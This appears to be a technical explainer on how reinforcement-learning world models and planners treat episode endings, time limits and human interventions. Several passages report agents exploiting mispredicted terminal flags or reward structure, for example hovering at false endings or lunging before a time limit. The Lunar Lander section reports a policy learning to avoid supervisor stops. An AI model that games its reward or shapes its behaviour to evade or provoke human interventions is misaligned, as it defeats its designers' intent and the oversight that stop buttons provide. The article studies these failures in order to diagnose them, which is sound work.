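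But the argument leaves out false endings. If the model wrongly predicts a termination probability of d = 0.1 per step in an empty part of the field, staying there is worth −0.092. Walking ten steps to the target region is worth −(1 − 0.99¹⁰) = −0.096, so an agent that trusts the model would rather stay where it is. In general, a false ending with probability d per step is about as good as a real ending 1/d steps away.

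In Nav2d, the upper agent is better protected against false endings than the lower one. Each of its steps covers eight moves but still carries a penalty of only 0.01, because the upper model averages the rewards. A target ten moves away is only two upper steps away, so a false ending needs a probability of about 0.5 to compete with it. At 50 moves, the limit of an episode, the probability would still have to be about 0.14. This protection comes from the short distances, so in a large maze with the same penalties, a false ending could compete at a much lower probability.

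Schiewer and colleagues counted rollouts with several positive rewards, but this count could not have detected the problem because no step in the unmodified task gives a positive reward. To find false endings, they would have had to count the rollouts that the model ended outside the target region. Their results suggest that any harm was small, since the two-level system matched the single-level agent's final score in the unmodified task when the upper level's actions consisted of four or eight numbers.

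The explanation given for Pointmaze is sound. Touching a ball earns the agent a reward but doesn't end the episode, which runs for a fixed number of steps. The agent can collect many rewards in reality by staying near the ball, so it gains nothing from an error in the flag.

### Why endings are hard to learn

An episode contains many steps but at most one ending. In the recorded robot data used by *FaST* (2026), a method for generating artificial training data, endings make up less than 1% of steps, so a model that never predicts an ending is right more than 99% of the time. In data with 1% endings, a model could match the overall rate by predicting a probability of 0.01 at every step. But it would miss nearly every real ending, and at γ = 0.99 it would make the total of future penalties look about half as large everywhere else.

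Episodes also often end at a sharp boundary. In one of these tasks, a one-legged robot hops until its height or the angle of its body leaves a fixed range, at which point d changes from 0 to 1. A neural network tends to predict a gradual change instead, with false endings on one side of the limit and missed endings on the other. The agent can then exploit whichever error earns it more reward. *FaST* replaces the network with 50 decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, and chooses the cutoff so that the model predicts as many endings as the data contains. This corrects the number of endings but doesn't guarantee that they are in the right places.

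A successful trip in Nav2d may take only ten moves, or two chunks, so about half of the chunks contain an ending. Endings are therefore not rare enough to explain the upper model's errors, which supports Schiewer and colleagues' explanation that the unusual actions cause the errors.

Designers also have to choose whether they would rather accept false endings or missed ones. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trains a separate network to predict endings in 26 Atari games. It gives the rare endings extra weight, then selects the network for precision, the share of predicted endings that are real. This avoids rollouts that stop too early, but a more cautious network usually misses more endings. In all but two of the games, rewards are never negative, so an agent could exploit missed endings. The agents still did fairly well in the real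 games, with a median score about 77% of the way from random play to the expert that supplied the data.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured missed endings directly. They trained a language model to act in ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science tasks. The agent types commands, and using "focus on" with the wrong object ends the task in failure. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task within 40 actions and 0 otherwise. A separate world model predicts the text that follows each possible action, including any notice that the episode has ended.

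One version of the world model kept learning from the agent's new experience, while another stayed fixed. Both started from the same model. Over four phases of training, they predicted these shares of the steps that really ended an episode:

| Training iterations | Updated model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 74% | 51% |
| 25–36 | 73% | 52% |
| 37–48 | 74% | 50% |
| 49–60 | 75% | 49% |

The updated model also predicted the exact text of the next observation in 84% to 86% of cases throughout, while the fixed model's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. Fresh data helped considerably, but the updated model still missed a quarter of the endings, a share that hardly changed after the first phase. The fixed model's results come from a single run, and the two models were tested on different situations because their agents behaved differently.

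These shares don't show how often the models predicted false endings. Indirect evidence suggests that the updated model rarely did. Late in training, Gao and colleagues compared pairs of actions from the same situation that led to different results. The model favoured the better action in 95% of pairs where it predicted that exactly one action would end the episode, and in 62% of pairs where it predicted that neither would.

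In ScienceWorld, Gao and colleagues give a predicted success a value of 1 and a predicted failure a value of 0. If the model misses an ending, the agent uses its own estimate of the chance of success. For example, if this estimate is 0.5, a missed failure looks better than it is, and a missed success looks worse. A falsely predicted success would be especially attractive because it gives the full value of 1 immediately.

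### Correcting errors with fresh data

New data mainly corrects errors that attract the agent. If an agent goes to a false ending to escape penalties, the episode continues, and the recorded data can correct the model. If continuing is worth more than zero, the agent avoids the false ending and never collects the evidence against it, so the error could block a good route indefinitely. When steps carry penalties, a goal looks useless if the model fails to predict that the episode ends there, so the agent has no reason to go there and discover the ending. Some random exploration is necessary to correct errors that keep the agent away.

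Gao and colleagues also use real experience to measure how often the world model and the agent's value estimates ranked the better action higher. They replay an episode up to a random step, try a different action and compare the two results. If the rankings did not lead to better results in recent comparisons, the agent gives them less weight or ignores them. In a test with one run per method, the agent completed 54.9% of tasks with these checks and 44.0% when it gave every ranking full weight. The model also predicts only one step ahead, so an agent cannot repeatedly collect an imagined reward, as one did in Nav2d.

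### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. If their errors differ, averaging their predictions reduces the effect of any single error. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, tested this with world models that predict when a trained agent will fail. They ranked 3,000 new starting situations, ran the 50 with the highest predicted risk in the real simulator and counted the failures that they had not already recorded:

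| Task | One model | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 12.7 | 21.5 |
| Driving on a track | 7.7 | 12.2 |

Choosing the highest predictions also selects for errors, much as maximising predicted return does for an agent. The ensembles found more real failures in every task, but more than half of their choices didn't fail. Failures were rare when Xu and colleagues ran the final agents again, ranging from 1.4% of episodes in parking to 12.8% in driving.

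Averaging several models' predictions works better against missed endings than against false ones. If one of five models gives a real ending with a reward of 1 a probability of only 0.1, while the other four give it 0.9, the average is 0.74. This reduces the predicted value of staying from 9.2 to 1.35. If one model instead gives a false ending a probability of 0.1, while the other four correctly predict 0, the average is 0.02. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the predicted value is then −0.34 instead of the correct −1, so the false ending still looks as good as a real one about 41 steps away.

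A pessimistic agent uses whichever prediction in the ensemble gives the lowest target. For the terminal flag, that is the highest d when V(s′) is positive and the lowest d when V(s′) is negative. In the two examples, this gives values of 1.11 and −1, which are equal or close to the correct ones. A fixed rule such as "assume an ending whenever one model predicts it" would protect an agent with positive rewards but encourage an agent with penalties to exploit false endings.

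Pessimism can also make an agent avoid a real goal. If one of the five models misses the ending there, an agent with penalties assumes that the penalties continue. It may stay away until it has collected enough data for all five models to agree. Such disagreements are more likely when endings are rare. Designers often train each model on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, to make the models differ. Tennenholtz and colleagues do this for their model of human interruptions, where a stopped episode provides one example of an ending and many of continuing. If the data contains only three endings, such a sample leaves out all three about 5% of the time. *FaST* avoids this by training every tree on the full data and choosing the splits at random.

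An ensemble doesn't help if all its models make the same mistake. Schiewer and colleagues' agents already used a form of pessimism, taking the lower of two value estimates for each state, one from the current value network and one from a slowly changing copy of it. Both networks learned from rollouts with the same wrong flags, so both could overestimate the value of hovering at the border. Schiewer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new data to correct their models.

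A designer who knows that a reward comes only with an ending could also remove the mismatch by linking the two predictions. In the modified Nav2d, the model could calculate the entry reward as 1 times the predicted termination probability, instead of predicting it separately. By the earlier calculation, hovering could then never be worth more than 1. Schiewer and colleagues did not try this. The Atari world models do something similar, with a single output for each combination of a positive, zero or negative reward and a flag of 0 or 1. A model with these outputs can learn that a certain reward always comes with an ending, though the agents in that study trained with separate predictors. Linking the predictions does not stop an agent from exploiting false endings in a task with penalties on every step, because the agent there gains from the flag alone.

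## How planners and imagined rollouts count a predicted ending

A world model usually predicts the terminal flag as a probability, so the algorithm using it needs a rule for how a prediction of, say, 0.48 affects the rest of a rollout. This rule matters for agents that train on imagined rollouts, such as Schiewer and colleagues' agents, and for planners. At every real step, a planner tries many action sequences in the world model, estimates the return of each and carries out the first action of one of the best.

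### Hard cuts and soft weights

Suppose a robot plans three steps ahead. Walking gives a reward of 1 per step and striding gives 2. The planner sums these rewards and adds V, the agent's value estimate for the state after the third step, which is 20 in both cases. Without discounting, walking is worth 23 and striding 26.

Now suppose the world model predicts some chance that striding ends in a fall. With a hard cut, the planner compares each predicted flag with a threshold, here 0.5, and counts nothing after a step that exceeds it. With soft weighting, it multiplies each later reward by the predicted probability that the episode is still running. If the predicted flags are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the plan is worth

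r₁ + (1 − d₁)r₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)r₃ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)V

The two rules give striding these values:

| Predicted flags | Hard cut | Soft weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 0, 0.48, 0 | 26 | 15.4 |
| 0, 0.52, 0 | 4 | 14.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 26 | 20.0 |

Walking is still worth 23. Under the hard cut, raising one flag from 0.48 to 0.52 lowers the value of striding by 22 points and reverses the robot's choice. Noise in a learned model could easily change the flag by that much. Under soft weighting, the same change moves the value of striding by less than a point, and the robot walks in both cases.

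The last row shows the weakness of soft weighting. If the robot would never fall and the three predictions of 0.1 are noise, the hard cut correctly ignores them, while soft weighting makes the robot walk needlessly. If the rewards are penalties, the same noise makes a plan look better, as any falsely predicted ending would.

Soft weighting gives the correct expected return when the predicted probabilities are accurate. The idea is older than today's world models, as *Learning to Predict Independent of Span* (2015) describes predictions that terminate softly at each step.

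An algorithm can also sample the flag from its predicted distribution, as *Simulus* (2025), which combines several improvements to world-model agents, does. If the predicted probability of termination on the second step is 0.48, 48% of rollouts would stop there with a return of 4, and the rest would reach a return of 26. The average return is 15.4, the same as with soft weighting, but each rollout either stops or continues at that step, as with a hard cut.

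Zero padding applies a hard cut to rollouts that must all have the same length. The planner lets the rollout continue but replaces every reward after the ending, as well as the final value, with 0. If it kept the final value, a striding plan that ends in a fall on the second step would be worth 2 + 2 + 0 + 20 = 24, and the robot would choose it over walking. A planner can also subtract a penalty at the predicted ending, but the penalty's size then has to be chosen, as discussed earlier.

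Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined rollouts, weights each imagined reward by the predicted probability that the episode has not already ended. Brandenburger, Rodriguez and Behnke (2021), in *Mapless Humanoid Navigation Using Learned Latent Dynamics*, point out that this can shrink a reward given on arrival at a goal, because the predicted termination flag tends to rise gradually as the agent approaches. If the flag reaches 0.5 one step too early, an arrival bonus of 10 counts as only 5.

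### Searching past the end of a game

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, uses the rules of the game while it searches. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search stops and uses the true result. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, the program gives terminal positions no special treatment, so its search can continue past the end of the game.

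To make searching past an ending harmless, MuZero treats endings as absorbing states during training, and its network learns to predict the same value at every step after the end. In a board game the network predicts the final result, so a won game should still be worth 1 however many moves the search adds. This training also gives the model something to learn from after an ending, which Schiewer and colleagues' world model did not have.

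In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested whether MuZero's predicted values hold after a game ends. They trained an extra network to reconstruct the board from MuZero's internal states and examined its searches in Gomoku, where the first player with five stones in a row wins. In one search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Such impossible positions made up a larger share of the search near the end of a game and when the search was bigger. Over 500 games, Guei and colleagues ran the model for 100 steps past the end and found that its values stayed accurate for about ten steps.

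That is beyond the five steps over which the model was trained, and MuZero's play in Gomoku kept improving with larger searches. But Gomoku is a favourable case because only the final result counts. In a task with a reward at every step, the model must also learn to predict a reward of 0 at each step after the end, or the errors will add up.

### Why a short horizon hides the cost of an ending

The simplest planners add up the predicted rewards for a fixed number of steps, the planning horizon, and ignore any later rewards. A predicted ending therefore removes from the total only the rewards the agent would have received in the remaining steps of the horizon.

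Suppose a robot can run steadily for 7 points per step, or lunge forward for 8 points per step and fall after 28 steps. With a horizon of 30 steps, running earns 210 points and lunging earns 224, so the planner lunges. With a horizon of 100, it chooses to run, because running earns 700 and lunging still earns 224. Lunging loses the robot more than 6,700 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps.

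Replanning can help. Two steps later the fall is only 26 steps away, lunging is worth 208, and the planner switches to running if the robot can still recover. But if the robot can no longer regain its balance from 40 steps before it hits the ground, a planner with a horizon of 30 cannot account for the fall until it is too late to prevent it.

A longer horizon makes good plans harder to find. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states where one action out of ten moves forward and the other nine lead to an absorbing state worth nothing. If a planner with a perfect model tries 1,000 random action sequences, it has a 63% chance of finding one that survives three steps, but only a one in ten million chance of finding one that survives ten.

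A planner can instead keep its horizon short and add a learned value for the last state, as in the robot example at the start. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner for simulated robots, looks only three steps ahead and relies on such a value for the rest. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested a planner that used TD-MPC2's learned dynamics without the value to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The results were close to random with horizons of up to ten steps, and the planner needed horizons of 20 to 50 steps to succeed. These tasks don't test early endings, but they show how much a three-step planner depends on its value estimate. Without that estimate, it would count a fall as losing only the next few rewards.

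### The early termination dilemma

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which compared 11 model-based algorithms with four model-free ones. Several of the 18 tasks reused the same simulated robots but added early termination, which ends the episode when the robot falls. Early termination usually saves training time for model-free algorithms, but it made many of the model-based ones perform worse. Wang and colleagues could not find a fix and named the problem the early termination dilemma.

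Errors in the model were not the only cause. In one set of tests, the planner used the true simulator as its model and searched with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples new action sequences around the best ones so far. The robots were a four-legged Ant, a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Walker2D:

| Robot | No early endings | Early endings, planner ignores them | Early endings, planner counts them | Counts them, horizon of 100 |
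|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12,115 | 226 | 8,074 | 4,340 |
| Hopper | 3,232 | 257 | 260 | 818 |
| Walker2D | 7,720 | 255 | 105 | 6,310 |

Counting the endings greatly improved the Ant's score but didn't help the Hopper's and lowered the Walker2D's. Planning over 100 steps, instead of the 30 that Wang and colleagues generally recommend for this planner, restored most of the Walker2D's score, as one would expect if 30 steps had been too short to capture the consequences of falling. The Hopper recovered only a quarter of its original score, and the Ant's score nearly halved, perhaps because good sequences of 100 steps are much harder to find.

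The paper's main results table lists scores of 226, 257 and 255 for this planner with early endings, but those scores come from the version that ignores endings. A planner that counts them scores 8,074. A reader who sees only that table would wrongly conclude that even a perfect model cannot keep the Ant on its feet.

### Comparing scores with and without early endings

Ending episodes early changes what the return measures. In Hopper and Walker2D, the reward is the robot's forward speed plus a bonus of 1, minus a small effort penalty and minus 3 × (height − 1.3)². A robot lying motionless at a height of 0.2 gets 1 − 3 × 1.1² = −2.63 per step, so random actions score −2,457 over 1,000 steps in Walker2D, but only −3 if the episode ends when the robot falls.

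The same effect can make a planner appear to improve. A planner that tries random action sequences in the true simulator scored −2,467 in Hopper without early endings and 220 with them. Its score rose because penalties stopped when the robot fell, not because it hopped better. Scores with and without early endings agree only if the robot never enters a terminal state. The CEM planner that scored 3,232 without early endings evidently did enter such states, since a version that ignored endings scored 257 once they applied.

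Early endings may also hurt planners by removing the negative rewards that follow a fall. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for standing still and could fall ten steps before the end of the planning horizon. Without early endings, falling changes the total reward for those ten steps from +10 to −26, a loss of 36 points. If the rewards after the fall are zero, the loss is only 10 points. The ending removes most of the evidence that falling is bad, and a planner with a short horizon has little other information to use.

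Algorithms that learn a value over the whole future are less affected by this. On Walker2D with early endings, the model-free methods TD3 and SAC scored 3,300 and 2,216 after 200,000 steps. The CEM planner, which has a shorter horizon, scored only 105 despite having a perfect simulator. PPO, which usually needs more data, reached 306. All four scores come from the same version of the task.

### Five schemes with a learned model

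Wang and colleagues then tried five schemes, A to E, with PETS, a planner that uses CEM with an ensemble of learned models:

| Scheme | Real episode ends at a fall | Treatment during planning | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Ignores endings | 1,166 | 1,125 | −493 |
| B | Yes | Subtracts a penalty | 82 | 129 | −3 |
| C | Yes | Pads with zero rewards | 111 | 802 | 291 |
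| D | Yes | Ignores endings | 171 | 702 | −79 |
| E | Yes | As C, with extra real steps after the ending | 163 | 684 | 143 |

(The paper lists column D before column C.) In scheme E, the agent kept acting for, say, 100 steps after an ending to give the model the missing data on what happens around the boundary, but this did not clearly help.

Zero padding scored best among schemes B to E for the Hopper and the Walker2D, but the evidence is weak. Each score averages four runs, which varied widely. Scheme A's score for the Walker2D is −493 in this comparison and 260 in the main table, with standard deviations above 500 both times. Differences of one or two hundred points between schemes may well be noise.

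Making the penalty 2 to 30 times larger didn't solve the problem either. With the learned model, the Ant's score rose from 82 to about 200 at most. With the true simulator, it stayed near 8,000 for most penalty sizes but dropped to 1,941 for one, where the runs varied enormously. The table with these results also misleadingly lists 1,166 as the learned model's score when the planner is unaware of endings. That score comes from scheme A, where episodes don't end early. The planner that ignored real endings scored 171.

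The trouble also affected ME-TRPO and SLBO, two algorithms that train on imagined rollouts. Wang and colleagues tested both with and without ending the rollouts early, and they recommend not ending them early.

### Puppeteer's soft truncation

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) presents Puppeteer, a system that moves a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. One agent uses visual input to set target positions for the head, hands and feet, and a second agent computes the joint movements. Both are TD-MPC2 planners. An episode ends after 500 steps or as soon as anything but a foot touches the floor.

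The original TD-MPC2 cannot predict such endings, so Puppeteer adds a termination head, a network output that gives the probability of an ending for a given state and action. The head learns from the recorded flags together with the rest of the world model. During training, Puppeteer uses the true flags and sets the value after a real ending to zero, as usual. Planning has to rely on noisy predictions, and setting the value to zero at each predicted ending would make a plan's value jump around. Puppeteer instead keeps a running weight that falls as the predicted chance of an ending accumulates, and multiplies later rewards and values by it.

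The paper gives no formula for this weight but describes it as "capped at 0". A product of continuation probabilities could never fall below 0, so the cap suggests that Puppeteer subtracts the termination probabilities from 1. With a termination flag of 0.4 on three successive steps, a product would give a weight of 0.22, while subtraction would give a weight of 0.

The paper states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had explored termination signals in planning with a world model before, but Wang and colleagues had tested several schemes five years earlier. The paper doesn't compare soft truncation with a hard cut. The ordinary TD-MPC2 agent in its experiments had the same termination head and earned about as much reward as Puppeteer on most tasks, so the results are little evidence of how much the soft weight helps. The endings themselves were useful, since TD-MPC2 degenerated into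 highly unrealistic movements without the rule about touching the floor.

### Whether later methods have resolved the dilemma

World models from 2025 and 2026 often predict endings with a small separate network. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) does this so that a large environment model can be trained in advance and each new task requires only a light predictor of rewards and endings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) averages the outputs of several such predictors. It also randomizes the maximum length of its rollouts so that the agent cannot exploit a fixed horizon.

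The best evidence on planning comes from Chang and colleagues, whose planner MRS.Q looks three steps ahead, rounds each predicted flag to 0 or 1 and adds a learned final value. They also gave errors in the flag ten times as much weight in training as in MR.Q, the method without search on which they built it. These are the average scores on five robot tasks, four of which end when the robot falls, on a scale where TD3 scores 1:

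| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 |
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 |
| MR.Q with ordinary search | 0.67 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 |

So a planner can now do well on tasks with early endings, which Wang and colleagues' planners mostly could not. But MRS.Q performs only slightly better than the same method without search, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

Chang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mainly to overestimated values. The search tends to pick actions that the value estimate has had little training on, especially those it overvalues. MRS.Q therefore takes the lowest of ten value estimates. When it used the lower of two randomly chosen estimates instead, its score fell by 0.49 points on these tasks but did not fall on a set of tasks without early endings. Endings may make overestimation worse, though Chang and colleagues note that the second set also has smoother rewards.

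On individual tasks, search lowered TD-MPC2's score for all four robots that can fall and raised it by 6,502 on HalfCheetah, which has no early endings. But ordinary search lowered MR.Q's score on HalfCheetah by 8,395, so early endings cannot fully explain how search affects scores.

The printed MRS.Q algorithm also has a likely misprint. At every step it replaces its record of whether the episode has ended, when it should keep that record once an ending has occurred. Suppose every reward is 1, the final value is 90, γ is 0.99 and the model predicts an ending on the first step but not on the next two. The plan should be worth 1, but the printed version omits only the second reward and gives 89.3. A comment beside the line calls the quantity "accumulated", which suggests that the intended rule multiplies the flags together.

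The collapse that Wang and colleagues saw is therefore avoidable, most plausibly because newer planners better estimate what lies beyond their horizon. None of these experiments isolates how the planner counts endings, so they don't show whether a hard cut or a soft weight is better. Any rule also depends on how accurately the flag is predicted. The updated text-game model of Gao and colleagues missed a quarter of the endings, although it recognised 99% of the commands that the game would reject.

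### Separate predictions for success and failure

All these rules use a single flag for both falls and arrivals. Brandenburger and colleagues instead had their agent predict the two separately. Their humanoid robot had to walk to a target without hitting obstacles. An episode ended in success when the robot came close enough to the target, or in failure when it tilted so far that a fall was imminent.

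Most of the reward came from being near the target, which encouraged loitering. One version of the robot, which used only camera images, earned an average of 108.5 points per episode without reaching the target once in 100 test scenes. Another version reached the target in 70 scenes but averaged only 104.4 points. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that the camera-only robot may have stood in front of the target.

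Their two predictors output smooth signals that rise as the robot approaches either kind of ending. The agent's training objective adds the signals to the value of each imagined state, each with its own weight:

value + λ_s × (predicted success) + λ_f × (predicted failure)

Success can then attract the agent and failure repel it, whether the ordinary rewards are positive or negative. The signals do not reduce later rewards, so they avoid the shrinking arrival bonus that Brandenburger and colleagues criticise in Dreamer.

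For this to work, λ_s must be positive and λ_f negative. The paper gives λ_s = −1150 and λ_f = 3250, which would reward falling over under its formula. The trained robot walked to its target, so the printed signs are probably a mistake, perhaps because the program subtracts these terms where the formula adds them.

With both predictors, the robot reached the target in 86 of 100 test scenes, compared with 70 for the version without them. The comparison removes both predictors at once, so it doesn't show whether two work better than one. It also doesn't show whether a simple reward for arriving and penalty for falling would have done as well.

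## Time limits and human interventions recorded as endings

A terminal flag can be wrong even when no model predicts it, because a program may stop an episode for a reason outside the task and record the stop as if the task had ended.

Suppose an agent balances a pole, earns +1 per step and could go on forever. With γ = 0.99, every balanced state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A time limit stops each episode after 1,000 steps. If the program stores the last step with d = 1, the target for that step is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The agent learns to expect no further reward after that step, even though the pole was still upright.

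A false ending removes γV(s′) from the target, which has the same effect as adding a reward of −γV(s′). In this example, that is a penalty of 99. If every step gave a reward of −1, it would be a bonus of 99.

### Conflicting targets at a time limit

Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier steps. An agent that could observe the time step would learn a value of 9.6 for a balanced pole ten steps before the limit and 63.4 for one 100 steps before it. Most agents can't observe it, so a balanced pole looks the same at step 5 and at step 1,000. The same state has a target of about 100 on most visits and 1 on a few, and the agent's estimate settles in between. If the agent spends the whole episode in one state, one step in 1,000 has the false flag, and the estimate is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. With a limit of 100 steps, it would be about 50.

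*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. The size of the error changes as the agent learns. A robot that falls after 50 steps never reaches the time limit, while one that has learned to walk reaches it in nearly every episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without access to the remaining time on 19 simulated control tasks. The two versions often did equally well at first, but then the one without that information levelled off.

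Algorithms that reuse old experience have a further problem. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with a maze in which every step gives −1 and an episode stops after 200 steps. Early in training, the agent reaches the limit in an arbitrary cell. If the program stores this as an ending, the target is −1, as if the agent had stepped into the goal, so the cell looks attractive. The agent keeps learning from such steps as long as they stay in its memory. Performance fell quickly as the memory grew. When the learner kept V(s′) at the time limit, the size of the memory made almost no difference.

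### Two correct treatments of a time limit

If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the state, so that a balanced pole with one step left and a balanced pole with 500 steps left have separate values. The target for the last step is then correctly the reward r alone. In one of their examples, the agent gets 0 for waiting and 1 for jumping, but after the jump it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know the remaining time can't tell which step that is.

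A simulated one-legged robot with a clock learned a similar trick. Its reward depended on forward speed, and shortly before the 300-step limit it threw itself forward to gain some extra distance. This is the right behaviour for a 300-step race but useless for a robot that has to keep hopping, because the robot would fall just after the limit.

If the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, the target keeps V(s′). Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They report that a robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

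They also compare the treatments on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and an episode stops after three steps. The table applies their formulas to cells at different distances from the larger goal, ignoring the smaller one:

| Steps to the goal | Limit stored as an ending, no clock | Clock visible, three steps left | Bootstrapping at the limit |
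|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |

The mislabelled version is wrong whether the designer intended a three-step limit or no limit. With a three-step limit, the agent can't reach a goal four steps away and should stand still, but its estimate of 12 leads it to move towards the goal. With no limit, the same estimate is far too low, and the agent may settle for the smaller goal.

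Bootstrapping at the limit works only if V(s′) is reliable, so the agent needs experience acting from states like s′. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this reason. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. After n extra steps, the discounted sum of the missing rewards is at most r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it takes 459 extra steps per episode to bring this below 1.

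### How Gym split "done" into two signals

For years, the most widely used software, Gym (the predecessor of Gymnasium), made the mistake easy to make because it returned the same "done" signal whenever an episode stopped, whatever the reason. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known algorithm for playing Atari games) and found that only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial handled time limits correctly.

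Since version 0.26, Gym has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium does the same. A program restarts the environment if either is true, but it drops V(s′) from the target only if "terminated" is true.

The developers considered keeping a single signal that carried extra information, or returning a discount factor. They rejected both because old programs would have kept running with the old mistake. The new interface returns five values instead of four, so old programs fail until someone fixes them. By 2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* described bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience.

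Programmers still have to decide whether a given stop is a termination or a truncation. The Farama Foundation counts a time limit as a termination if it is built into the task, and Gymnasium includes a tool that adds the current time step to the agent's observations. Gymnasium's documentation gives a robot leaving its permitted area as an example of truncation, since the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. This example is less clear-cut than a time limit because the robot can cause the episode to end early by leaving the area. If leaving is a truncation, the robot has no reason to stay inside unless the designer adds a penalty.

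### Emergency stops in Lunar Lander

A human supervisor with a stop button also reacts to what the agent does, so the agent can learn to cause or prevent stops. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied this with simulated supervisors. One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The policy started as an imperfect imitation of an expert. The supervisor was another program, trained on the task's real reward. By default, it stopped the episode when the policy chose an action that was too much worse than the one the supervisor would have chosen.

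Their method gives the policy −1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 for any other step. It also applies a small penalty for departing from the original policy, which preserves the policy's ability to land. In a separate test, they recorded stops as terminations and set the reward for a stop to 0 as well. The policy learned to avoid interventions and its success rate collapsed, even though it should have stayed as it was because the reward no longer favoured or opposed interventions.

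Pronovost and colleagues explain that an early ending cuts off all later rewards and so outweighs every other term. This requires continuing to be worth more than zero, a condition their written objective doesn't meet. An agent that keeps the original policy incurs no penalty and receives 0 forever, which is also the value of an ending. The positive value probably came from the implementation. The learning algorithm, SAC, also rewards varied actions, with a weight that it adjusts during training, and the program replaces the original policy's action probabilities with a narrow bell curve. Either could give ordinary steps a small positive reward, which would add up to as much as 100 times its size with γ = 0.99. If that reward had been slightly negative, the policy might have learned to seek interventions.

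For their main experiments, Pronovost and colleagues recorded stops as truncations. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, this changes the step's target from −e to −e + γV(s′). A stop then lowers the target by exactly 1, and the original policy still matters.

With truncation, the full method landed successfully in 99% of test episodes, compared with 62% for a version without the penalty for departing from the original policy. When the supervisor stopped only fast descents near the ground, the version without the penalty learned to avoid the ground altogether. An agent can therefore still learn to avoid the task when the flag is correct, if its reward depends only on stops.

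Stopping an episode also keeps the agent from experiencing what would have come next. The full method succeeded 92% of the time when false alarms interrupted about 80% of otherwise good episodes, but only 61% of the time when they interrupted 99%. The evidence on the flag itself is narrower, since it comes from training curves on one task, and no human triggered the stops.

### When an intervention is a real ending

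The flag should be 1 if the stop permanently ends the reward that the designer wants the agent to maximise. It should be 1 when a passenger gets out of a self-driving taxi, since the taxi earns nothing more from that trip, but 0 when an engineer pauses a robot to change its battery, since the robot's task isn't over. Permanent shutdown also counts as an ending, while a cap on the length of a language model's answer may or may not.

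Tennenholtz and colleagues study interventions that really end the episode, using a driving game in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking. Five people marked the points at which continual discomfort would have made them stop the car, and a model trained on the resulting 512 examples stopped the agent during the game. An ordinary agent scored 4.9 on average, and one with a fixed penalty for each stop scored 7.4. An agent that predicted the chance of a stop and used it to discount later rewards scored 8.3, or 11.8 when it also lost reward in proportion to the predicted discomfort.

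Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding stops and collecting reward are the same goal, because a longer trip allows more reward. The argument holds in their model because rewards are never negative, but would fail for a car that mostly received penalties.

Many interventions lie between a battery change and the end of a trip, because the task resumes but the agent loses time. *ReBound* measures this with a small racing car that hits a wall, backs away under a separate controller and drives on. In one analysis, recovery took 38 steps on average. Suppose the car's position after recovery is worth 26. Storing the crash as an ending counts none of this. Bootstrapping as if recovery took no time counts 0.99 × 26 = 25.7, and discounting by the actual delay counts 0.99³⁹ × 26 = 17.6. The paper compares these treatments on three simulated tracks, with test episodes that end at the first collision:

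| Treatment of a crash | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 52.9 | 136.3 | 161.9 |
| Recovery takes no time | 11.1 | 84.5 | 52.7 |
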